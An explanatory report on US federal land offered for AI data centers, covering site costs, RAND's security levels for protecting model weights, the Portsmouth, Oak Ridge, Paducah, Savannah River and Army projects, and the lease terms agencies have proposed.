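# Frontier AI data centers on government sites and state-secured compute

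## What does it mean for a state to host or secure AI computing?

Companies train and run the most capable AI models in data centers, which are buildings, often several on one campus, filled with specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Private companies own the largest data centers, but since 2025 governments have begun to get involved in where they are built and how well they are guarded. The United States has offered companies federal land to build on, and allied governments have made their own offers. Some security researchers doubt that a company can protect a very valuable model from a foreign intelligence service without help from its own government. People call all of this "hosting" or "securing" AI computing, though the arrangements have rather little in common. When a company rents land from an army, for example, the contract determines whether the land comes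 with guards, security rules, or a right for the landlord to switch off the company's machines.

### What a frontier cluster is, and what one costs

Training is the long calculation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. A training cluster is the group of linked chips that runs this calculation. President Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defined a frontier AI data center as one where a company could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly equals or beats the best then in existence. Because this standard depends on the best existing models, it keeps rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

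The largest AI data center in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI, a research group that sizes data centers from satellite images and permits, estimates that its computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts, excluding cooling. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, is second at 1,037 megawatts. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

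Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the site from August 2026, puts its capital cost at $35.8 billion when the hardware drew 946 megawatts, and projects $58 billion at 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The other $14 billion has to cover the building, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labour and land, so free land from a government would barely reduce the total cost.

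A site that comes with power and permits is worth far more to a builder than a cheap site without them, because delay is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, or roughly $700 million a month, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. Most of that is the cost of buying the machines, which the owner bears whether or not they have electricity. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion.

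### What there is to steal

All this spending produces a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which take up terabytes of storage for a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, calls the weights an AI company's crown jewels because a thief can use them without the chips, data and methods that went into training them. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which can perhaps be worked out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated costs under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and no one can recall the copy. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model before mid-2024, and arguably two, pointing to cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

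Training methods are another target for theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained this technique before publication could have made any language model of its own much more usable.

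Model weights and methods also leak in different ways. Weights take up terabytes on known servers, so they are hard to move unnoticed. Someone may be able to explain a method in a conversation outside the building, so a guarded data center protects methods much less.

### Four questions and five arrangements

Four questions are enough to classify most projects: who owns the land, who owns the machines, who runs them, and who sets and enforces the security rules.

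Even where no government is involved, one company may own a data center's chips while another uses them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, the older neighbour of Colossus 2, but that Anthropic uses all of the capacity under an agreement of May 2026. Anthropic's models therefore run in a competitor's building. On public land, too, the site developer (the company that signs the lease and builds the data center) may have no secrets there, while the AI developer (the company that trains the model) has secrets to protect but no contract with the landlord.

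Arrangements with a government in them range from a plain lease to a facility that the state runs itself.

| Arrangement | Land | Machines | Operation | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data center on leased public land | State | Company | Company | Company |
| The same, with state-controlled access | State | Company | Company | State at the gate, company inside |
| Accredited private cloud serving a government | Often company | Company | Company | State sets and checks the rules, company applies them |
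| Government-owned, contractor-operated facility | State | State | Contractor | State sets the rules, contractor applies them |
| State-run facility | State | State | State | State |

Executive Order 14141 is an example of the plain lease. President Biden told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites that private companies could lease, with the companies paying for construction. The order listed ten characteristics of a good site, including suitable soil, nearby transmission lines and fast telecommunications. None concerned how easily guards could defend the site, though elsewhere in the order Biden called for better physical and cyber security at AI laboratories. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, but the government kept leasing federal land.

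A familiar example of state-controlled access is the launch pad that SpaceX leases inside Cape Canaveral Space Force Station. SpaceX flies rockets from the pad, but the Space Force decides who can enter the base. A private data center inside a military base could work the same way.

Accreditation is a formal government decision that a facility or system may handle information of a given sensitivity. Amazon has run accredited cloud services for the US intelligence agencies since 2014. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which houses some of the world's fastest supercomputers, is government-owned and contractor-operated. The Department of Energy owns it, and UT-Battelle, a non-profit partnership, manages it. The National Security Agency runs its own data center in Utah.

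Public land is neither necessary nor sufficient for state security. An accredited cloud can be on the company's own land, yet the government has far more say over its security than over that of a company that only leases public land. "State-secured compute" should therefore mean computing that a government protects, sets security requirements for, or certifies as secure, whoever owns the machines, and a lease alone does not meet that definition.

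### RAND's security levels

Most people in the field measure security using the levels in RAND's 2024 report. Nevo and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attack with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Their rough means | Some of what it adds |
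|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, an ordinary commercial data center |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, sweeps for hidden devices, an insider-threat program |
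| SL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

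A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, while SL5, the highest level, requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system does so.

To build the scale, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The team then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against, and made further adjustments after discussion. The scale therefore rests on expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the upper levels, where some thought that SL3 measures would stop all attackers and others thought that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

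RAND concludes that effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. This matters for government sites because a fence and armed guards deal mainly with unauthorised physical access, one of the nine categories.

RAND also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Models that interact with the internet could not then withstand the strongest attackers, and RAND thought the missing security measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

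AI companies have since adopted the scale somewhat loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's framework as recommending security levels "generally aligned" with RAND's. The framework recommends level 2 for a model that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt the stricter level together. It includes RAND's goals and principles but leaves out the concrete measures, so a company can cite a level without taking the measures RAND listed for it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the leading companies at about SL3, which would stop criminals and many insiders but not a capable state. This estimate is a commentator's judgement, not an audit. The same commentary describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised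 users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

Two later works extend the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes and added a parallel set of levels for training methods, so a company might secure its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. The experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence gathering, meaning bribery, planted employees and careless talk.

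The other is a draft standard for SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In their design, the company does its training and research on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, and keeps the weights in an even more isolated enclave whose outgoing link is physically too slow to copy them out. They borrow the construction rules for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets, but they make the company's own security chief the accrediting authority and replace government clearances with private vetting. A company could therefore follow the draft fully without any state involvement, though the drafters doubt that private vetting would be good enough.

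### Three claims for state hosting

That doubt underlies the main argument for involving the state, which is that it would improve protection. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the same may be true of the upper levels of protection for methods. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Much of this help, such as vetting staff or developing secure hardware, could be provided just as well to a data center on private land. The strong case these works make for state assistance is therefore weaker as a case for using government sites.

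Supporters also expect government sites to be faster to build on. Order 14141 set a goal of finishing permitting by the end of 2025 and having data centers running by the end of 2027. Private builders are already fast. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 239 megawatts of computing were in place by October. xAI put the site's gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, which suggests that a government could save builders time on approvals.

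The remaining claim is that hosting gives the public more control over a technology that has moved into private hands. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) documents that governments and universities hold a shrinking share of the world's AI supercomputing, and a government that acts as landlord can write conditions into a lease. But a legislature can also impose conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a plan that would require US companies to notify the government of large data centers and frontier training runs. Auditors could receive usage reports from the largest sites, and runs that broke the rules would have to stop. Since none of this requires the government to own the land, the case for hosting has to rest on powers that only a landlord has.

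## Which US government sites have been opened, and who is building on them?

By late 2026 US agencies had named companies to develop at least five federal sites. An affiliate of SB Energy has signed a lease at one of them, a former uranium plant in southern Ohio. Agencies have announced no lease for the other four. The Ohio site is also the only one of the five with an AI developer, OpenAI, as its named tenant, though much of the campus will stand on private land next to the federal site.

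### From frontier data centers to data centers in general

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, and gave the Secretaries of Defense and Energy until February 28 to find three sites each. The land was specifically for frontier computing, with clean energy facilities to be built along with the data centers. According to the text in the Federal Register, Biden also told the Secretary of the Interior to look for more room for the energy facilities on Bureau of Land Management land, so Interior land would hold power plants while the data centers went on Defense and Energy land.

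The search for sites continued after President Trump took office. In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 sites that could support AI data centers and their power supply. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the part of the department that looks after US nuclear weapons, recounted this when it chose a developer of its own.

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Section 4 revoked Biden's order, and the new order does not use the word "frontier". It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI training, simulation, synthetic data generation, or inference (running a finished model). A facility above that threshold would qualify even if it only answered chatbot users' questions. The threshold is less than a tenth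 of the power that the computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws.

In Section 9, which covers federal land, Trump told the Interior and Energy departments to offer "appropriate authorizations" for sites they identify, which opened the way for data centers themselves on Interior land. The two departments must consult the Department of Commerce about which companies should get the authorizations. The Secretary of Defense is to lease land on military bases competitively, subject to security considerations, but only when the Secretary thinks it necessary or desirable. The new instructions drop the minimum of three sites per department and the deadlines.

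Trump dropped the earlier preference for clean power. His list of equipment that the government should support includes gas turbines and coal plants as well as nuclear and geothermal equipment. All three Energy Department projects with a named developer now depend on new gas plants, at least at first.

### The search for developers

The Department of Energy cut its list of 16 sites to four that same month: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the plan a step towards "the next Manhattan Project", but the government paid for the Manhattan Project, while companies have to fund, build, run and eventually dismantle everything themselves under this plan.

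The Department of Energy opened land in Idaho first. On September 8, 2025, it invited applications for long leases there (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*). It had earlier identified about 44,000 acres (nearly 70 square miles) for the purpose. The department said it would favour applicants who combined a data center with new kinds of power, such as advanced nuclear reactors or enhanced geothermal systems. The first applications were due on November 7, and the department would accept later ones on a rolling basis.

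Three weeks later the department opened a competition for two plots at Oak Ridge, one in the East Tennessee Technology Park and one beside the national laboratory. Its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) quotes Under Secretary Darío Gil as saying that a winner would get a ground lease and a chance to work closely with the national laboratories. NNSA sought proposals for Savannah River around the same time, and the department asked for offers at Paducah in November.

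Companies had until December 1, 2025 to submit proposals for Oak Ridge, which was too late to meet Biden's goal of having sites fully permitted by the end of that year. The law firm Pillsbury thought in 2025 that the Department of Energy might choose developers as early as the fourth quarter, but the department announced its choices for Savannah River and Paducah in July 2026.

The table shows the status of the five sites that have an announced developer. The dates in the status column are the dates of the agencies' announcements.

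| Site | Agency | Site developer | Size | Legal status | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Energy | SB Energy | 10 GW planned; 189 acres of federal land, the rest private | **Signed lease** on the 189 acres (April 2026) | First 800 MW in 2028, completion in 2032 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | Carlyle | About 1,384 acres | Selection only, conditional (March 2026) | First operation in fiscal year 2027 |
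| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Army | CyrusOne | About 1,201 acres | Selection only, conditional (March 2026) | First operation in fiscal year 2029 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Energy (NNSA) | Amentum, with partners | 1 GW | Selection only, for lease negotiations (July 2026) | None given |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy | Brookfield; NextEra for the power | 1.8 GW | Selection and partnership, no lease announced (July 2026) | Completion in 2031 |

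In the table, only the Fort Bliss date would meet Biden's goal of having data centers running by the end of 2027.

### The four selections

In *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the Army announced that it had given Carlyle, an investment firm, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds of the investors KKR and BlackRock, the exclusive right to negotiate for one base each. It stressed that the deal was not yet final. The Army is using enhanced use leases, which let a military service rent out land that it is keeping but does not currently need. The US Army Corps of Engineers is handling the lease negotiations and advising on environmental review.

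The Army gave acreages but no power figures, so it is hard to say how these sites would rank among AI data centers. Fiscal year 2027 ends in September 2027, which leaves Carlyle about eighteen months from selection to first operation. That schedule is tight but plausible. The builders of Colossus 2 installed their first machines in about eight months, but they didn't have to negotiate a lease with the Army first.

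At Savannah River, NNSA chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. The plan is for a one-gigawatt data center and about two gigawatts of generation on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. DC BLOX (2026), a data center and fiber-network company, says it is the digital infrastructure partner in Amentum's consortium, which also includes energy companies. NNSA said, "Selection for negotiations does not constitute a final lease award." Any lease still has to get through permitting and safety and security evaluations.

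Paducah is another former uranium enrichment plant. Under the plan in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), Brookfield, an investment company, would develop and run the data center campus, and NextEra, an electricity company, would build and own the energy infrastructure. NextEra plans two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. Kentucky's Public Service Commission still had to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes the Paducah plans as "early stage".

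The 1.8 gigawatts at Paducah is the electricity supply for the whole campus. In *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, Tamborrino (2026) puts the computing at about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly less than Colossus 2 has now, and gives a completion date of 2032, while the department gives 2031. The companies expect to spend more than $100 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, 1.2 gigawatts would cost a little over $50 billion. The gas plant and batteries must account for some of the difference, and the total may also include replacement chips, but the announcement doesn't itemize the spending.

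### Portsmouth

The project that is furthest along is at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, Ohio, which enriched uranium during the Cold War. The site was on the department's list of 16, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, but was not among its four choices of July 2025. It moved ahead instead as part of a trade and investment agreement with Japan. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce departments announced a partnership with SB Energy and its Japanese parent, SoftBank, to build a 10-gigawatt data center and 10 gigawatts of new generation. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) puts Japanese funding for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation at $33.3 billion. SB Energy is also to spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio.

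Officials and executives broke ground on March 20. In a fact sheet released that day, the Department of Energy (2026) said it was leasing land at the site to an affiliate of SB Energy, which would also pay to speed up the clean-up of the old plant. The best evidence of a signed lease is an environmental notice of April 29, the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026), which states that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC "has leased" about 189 acres for AI and cloud data centers. The notice concerns an environmental assessment of "Batch 1" of the leased property, which suggests that the department expects to lease more.

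A 10-gigawatt campus needs far more than the 189 acres of federal land leased by April, and most of the rest appears to be private. SB Energy's application for federal permitting help, *Portsmouth Data Center*, describes a complex of data centers and gas plants on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. If both figures hold, the leased federal land is about 7% of the total. The company said it was not asking the Energy Department for any permitting support at that stage.

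The first buildings may not be on federal land. In March the department wrote, in *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026), that development would begin on the 189 acres. But the federal Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), which tracks the reviews now under way, lists two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, noticed the same pattern in SB Energy's applications to the state of Ohio and concluded that the location of OpenAI's first data centers was uncertain.

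A rough calculation suggests that the first phase will be built on the private land. Officials in Pike County (2026) expect up to seventeen buildings, and OpenAI has agreed to take about eight gigawatts of computing capacity. If the buildings are similar in size, each would hold about 470 megawatts, and the two on private land would hold about 940 megawatts, not far from the 800 that OpenAI expects in 2028. But the buildings may differ in size, and SB Energy could still put some of the first phase on the federal plot.

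OpenAI joined in August 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI starts paying only as each part is finished. The Energy Department's tenant is therefore SB Energy's affiliate rather than OpenAI. The announcement gives some detail on water, electricity bills and local jobs, but none on how the site will be guarded.

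Private companies also bear most of the financial risk. SB Energy did not expect any federal financing for the data centers, although the Department of Commerce awarded funding to the gas plants under the Japanese agreement. Nvidia, which will supply all the AI chips, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and has guaranteed part of the value of the leases. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, minus whatever the owners recovered by finding another tenant or selling. OpenAI would then have to reimburse Nvidia, but would be unlikely to repay much if it were insolvent.

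The sponsors have not published a total cost. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times report that the total could reach $500 billion. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, eight gigawatts of computing would cost about $350 billion. As at Paducah, power plants and later generations of chips might explain the difference.

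The project could still run into problems or delays. In June the government accepted it into FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews and publishes their timetables without waiving any environmental law. By late November agencies had completed two of the four reviews and expected to finish the rest in January 2027, instead of December as they had earlier planned. SB Energy had planned to begin construction in October, but it was still waiting for a permit it needs from the Army Corps of Engineers for work affecting streams and wetlands. Ohio's environmental agency had also returned one of the company's applications in July as incomplete.

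Pike County has not reached a final agreement with SB Energy either. In November its officials published proposed terms for public comment. Each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. The company would instead make payments worth $1.5 billion if it builds all seventeen.

### Is anyone planning to train frontier models on these sites?

OpenAI says it is contracting for capacity at Portsmouth because of its "projected long-term needs for frontier training" and growing demand for its products. It has not said how it will divide the machines between training and serving those products, and it may well not know yet, since the same chips can do either job. The federal Permitting Council called the whole project a "frontier training AI data center" in *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026).

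At its full eight gigawatts, the Portsmouth campus would certainly be big enough to be a leading training site, with more than six times the computing power of Colossus 2. The first phase would have 800 megawatts, which is less than Colossus 2 already has. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months until mid-2028, the largest site would have about four gigawatts of computing, five times as much as Portsmouth's first phase. OpenAI could still use the early buildings for smaller training runs or link them with other sites, but Portsmouth probably won't be a leading training site by itself until SB Energy has built the new power plants and transmission lines that the later phases need.

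The agencies' announcements for the other four sites mention neither an AI developer nor frontier training. The Energy Department describes Paducah as a campus for AI and high-performance computing. The Army calls its two projects commercial data centers and also expects them to increase the computing available to soldiers. Any of these sites might eventually be used to train frontier models, since Carlyle, CyrusOne, Amentum and Brookfield will presumably look for tenants or customers who can fill a very large data center, and AI developers are the obvious candidates. But a tenant that arrives after the lease is signed will have to accept the terms the site developer negotiated without it.

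## What must a company accept in return for the land?

A company that leases federal land for a data center has to pay rent and clear the site when it leaves. The government can also ask for things few private landlords would want, such as a say over who invests in the project or a share of its computing. President Biden planned to set conditions on the AI models as well, but the terms agencies have proposed since then mostly concern the land, the owners and the equipment.

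### What Biden's order would have required

In section 4(h) of Executive Order 14141, Biden told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to write ten conditions into their leases, as far as the law and national security allowed. Under some of these, tenants would have paid fair market value for the land and covered all the project's costs, including those of the government's environmental reviews. They would also have needed enough new clean power to match the data center's consumption hour by hour.

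Under the security condition printed in the Federal Register, tenants would have had to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The condition explicitly covered any model weights that a company used or stored at the site, even if it had trained the model elsewhere. Biden left the choice of standards to the Department of Commerce, which had to consult the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. He did not set a target like RAND's SL4 or SL5, so the required protection could have ranged from ordinary federal cybersecurity guidelines to something much stricter.

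The Secretary of Defense also had a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware on military sites and penalizing companies that didn't comply. The regulations had to include suitable "high-impact" standards from FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for federal agencies. The Secretary of Energy had to impose essentially the same rules on Energy Department land, as far as the law allowed.

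Companies that owned or operated the data centers would have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute and the company would then have jointly evaluated models on the site for national security risks and other serious dangers. The condition did not give the institute power to stop a company from training or releasing a model that did badly.

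Companies would also have had to disclose where their funding came from, and either Secretary could have told them to exclude an investor on national security grounds. This covered funding for the AI models running at the site as well as for the buildings.

Tenants would also have taken part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security. Where appropriate, they would have promised the government access to the models for national security work on terms at least as good as market rates, so the government would still have paid for access.

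A weaker condition required tenants to have a plan to offer startups and small companies any computing not used for frontier training or already allocated. A developer that used the whole site for training would have had nothing to offer them. Biden also wanted AI developers with their own data centers on federal land to buy a share of their advanced chips from US factories, or at least to draw up a plan for qualifying such chips.

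These conditions applied only to companies that signed a contract with the government, and those companies may not own the models. At Portsmouth, for example, the tenant is SB Energy's affiliate, while the models will belong to OpenAI. A tenant in that position would have had to promise the government evaluations of another company's models, and it could have kept that promise only by writing the same duty into its contract with the AI developer.

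All these conditions lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, about nine months before the Energy Department confirmed its lease at Portsmouth. His replacement order does not list lease terms. Its only security condition on leasing, as printed in the Federal Register, covers military bases and mentions "force protection", the military's term for keeping its own people and facilities safe. An agency could still ask a tenant for any of Biden's terms, but the President no longer requires it to do so.

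### Who may own and finance a data center at Oak Ridge

The U.S. Department of Energy started asking for bids at Oak Ridge about two months after the revocation. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), revised in October, sets out the terms for about 245 acres on two plots.

The department requires a bidder to be organised under US law, have majority US ownership and control, and have a physical place of business in the country. It will not review bids from foreign companies.

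A bidder must also certify that neither it nor anyone else in the project is an "entity of concern", as defined in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The category includes organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what US firms can export to them, and companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Energy Secretary can add anyone who seems to pose an unmanageable threat to national security or risk of intellectual property theft.

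The department will keep checking for foreign influence throughout the lease. If it finds a risk, it can require a person or company to leave the project, and it can end the lease if that isn't enough. The solicitation allows no appeal against these decisions. This is a serious risk for a company about to spend tens of billions of dollars, although a company with no significant foreign ties may consider it remote.

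An appendix lists clauses that the department may add to the lease, which would require the tenant to give advance notice of many kinds of change. The tenant would have to report new debts owed to anyone based in a "foreign country of concern", a term US law generally applies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and new institutional investors whose leaders have ties to such a country. It would also have to report every change to its board of directors, along with the directors' citizenship and voting rights, even if the change had no foreign connection.

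Tenants would also have to tell the department about equipment running code written in a country of concern, equipment from such a country that will connect to the internet, and any company from such a country that will have access to the equipment after delivery. Of all the ownership and supply rules, these probably do the most to protect model weights, since a spy agency could use a compromised component to get inside the network. But they don't require inspection, and they would not catch a US-made component that someone had tampered with.

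The department evidently does not apply the Oak Ridge ownership rule everywhere, since its tenant at Portsmouth is a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank. That project was part of the agreement with Japan, so the government had a diplomatic reason to be more flexible there.

It is also unclear how far these rules would apply to an AI developer that rents space from the leaseholder. The department wants to know who will use the data center, and its foreign-influence rules cover "project participants" and "partners". A developer that joins the bid would clearly count, but one that later buys computing by the hour, as a cloud customer does, might not. Biden's order would have left less doubt, because it allowed the Secretaries to exclude investors in any model running on the site.

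### The landlord's powers at Oak Ridge

The leaseholder would need written approval from the U.S. Department of Energy before subletting any part of the site or transferring the lease, and the department could refuse "for any justifiable reason". This would let the department vet an AI developer before it subleases space. A site developer could not guarantee space to an AI company until the department had agreed.

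Government staff could enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, for any purpose that does not conflict with the tenant's permitted use. The tenant would have to put up whatever fence the department thinks necessary, and the fence could not keep the department out in an emergency. The entry clause has no exception for rooms where a company keeps its model weights or does confidential research. A company could try to negotiate one, and an AI developer that wanted to limit access to a few vetted employees would probably insist on it.

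The department could end the lease under conditions the two sides would define later. When a lease ends for any reason, the tenant normally has to demolish its buildings and restore the land at its own expense. The department can instead keep some or all of the buildings "without compensation" to the tenant.

This could be very expensive if the lease ended early. A tenant could presumably take its computing hardware away, but much of the other $14 billion in Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt site is for buildings and equipment that would be hard to move. A company that lost its lease soon after finishing such a site could lose close to that amount. Its exposure would depend on how the lease defined the government's right to terminate and whether it treated equipment such as transformers as part of the buildings.

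A tenant could not pledge the lease or the project's income as collateral without the department's approval. Banks that finance large construction projects usually want the right to take over the lease if the borrower fails, so they would probably want the department's written consent before lending.

On the plot beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the tenant would have to dismantle its facilities and restore the land at least 24 months before the lease ended, so it would lose two years of operation. On the other plot, the tenant would have until 24 months after the lease ended. That plot includes the footprint of K-25, a Manhattan Project uranium plant that was a mile from end to end. The footprint is now part of a national historical park, and the department presumes that any data center there would have to convey the size of the old building.

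Bidders choose what rent to offer, and the department may accept payment in services, such as computing time for its researchers, where the law allows. The department is interested in computing time because it expects the laboratory to need more of it from as early as October 2028. But under federal law, a project on leased federal land can get a loan guarantee from the department's energy loan program only if it pays full market rent entirely in cash. A company that wants a guarantee for its power plant may therefore be unable to pay part of the same project's rent in computing time.

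### How much security comes with the lease?

For each of the two plots, the solicitation states, "There are no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions to the Property". The 95 acres next to the laboratory are outside its fence, and a state highway runs between the two parcels. The K-25 footprint is next to a museum with daily visitors, and tenants there would share roads with neighbouring businesses. A company that leased either plot would be near one of the government's most important research sites but outside its protected area.

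Another clause makes development and construction "subject to DOE security requirements". This is compatible with the other passage, which describes the land today, because the clause applies to what a tenant builds there. But it does not specify the requirements or cover what happens once the data center is running. The same list protects the laboratory from its tenant by banning structures and activities that would harm the security of the department's site.

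The lease also covers only the use of the land, with no services, unless the company negotiates for more. The company would therefore have to hire its own guards rather than count on federal guards to patrol its building.

The security plan is the requirement that could do most to protect model weights. Every bidder has to submit one covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, and the department expects to refine the winner's plan "based on existing standards". The department can review the tenant's security throughout the lease, demand improvements, and end the lease if a serious problem remains. This gives it enough power to insist on strong protection for weights, but none of the security clauses mentions weights or sets a minimum level of protection. The plan has to suit both the tenant's activities and the needs of the surrounding site, so the protection of weights would depend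 largely on whether the officials negotiating it considered the models worth protecting.

The department's scoring suggests that security was not its main concern. It ranks bids on five factors, and the most important are the return to the government and the bidder's finances. The security plan is one of seventeen topics within the project plan, which is one of the two least important factors. A mid-ranked factor includes the bidder's willingness to comply with security requirements, and the department can reject a bid that presents an unacceptable risk in any area. A bidder could therefore lose because of a terrible security plan but would gain little from an unusually good one.

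The type of contract explains part of this. The solicitation describes the lease as a real estate transaction to which federal purchasing rules don't apply. Those rules are the usual source of detailed security duties, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for developers. When an agency buys services from a data center, the contract typically includes cybersecurity controls, data-handling rules, and a duty to report incidents. A company that only rents land from the agency does not automatically take on any of these.

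The table sorts the main terms by what they protect. The Army has not published final leases, so its column is incomplete.

| What the terms protect | Order 14141 (revoked) | Oak Ridge solicitation | Army leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The land and the agency's work on it | Tenant pays for dismantling the site | Government entry; restoration of the land; no activities that harm the department's site | Government inspection; restoration of the land |
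| The supply chain, including investors | Disclosure and limits on investors; supply-chain security standards; US-made chips | Majority US ownership; no entities of concern; continuing foreign-influence review; notice of equipment changes | Unclear |
| The model weights | Security standards that name weights; extra safeguards for hardware | A security plan, with the details left to negotiation | Unclear |

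### Paying the Army in computing

The Army wants computing instead of rent. Its request for proposals (U.S. Army, 2026) offered land at four installations to companies that would design, finance, build, own and eventually dismantle commercial data centers. DefenseScoop reported that the Army aimed to "maximize [its] financial return" from the 50-year leases.

The Army will accept services or improvements worth at least as much as the cash rent, mainly computing capacity dedicated to military use, according to an Army spokesperson in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* (2026). Developers can sell the remaining capacity commercially. They must also build their own power and water supplies, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

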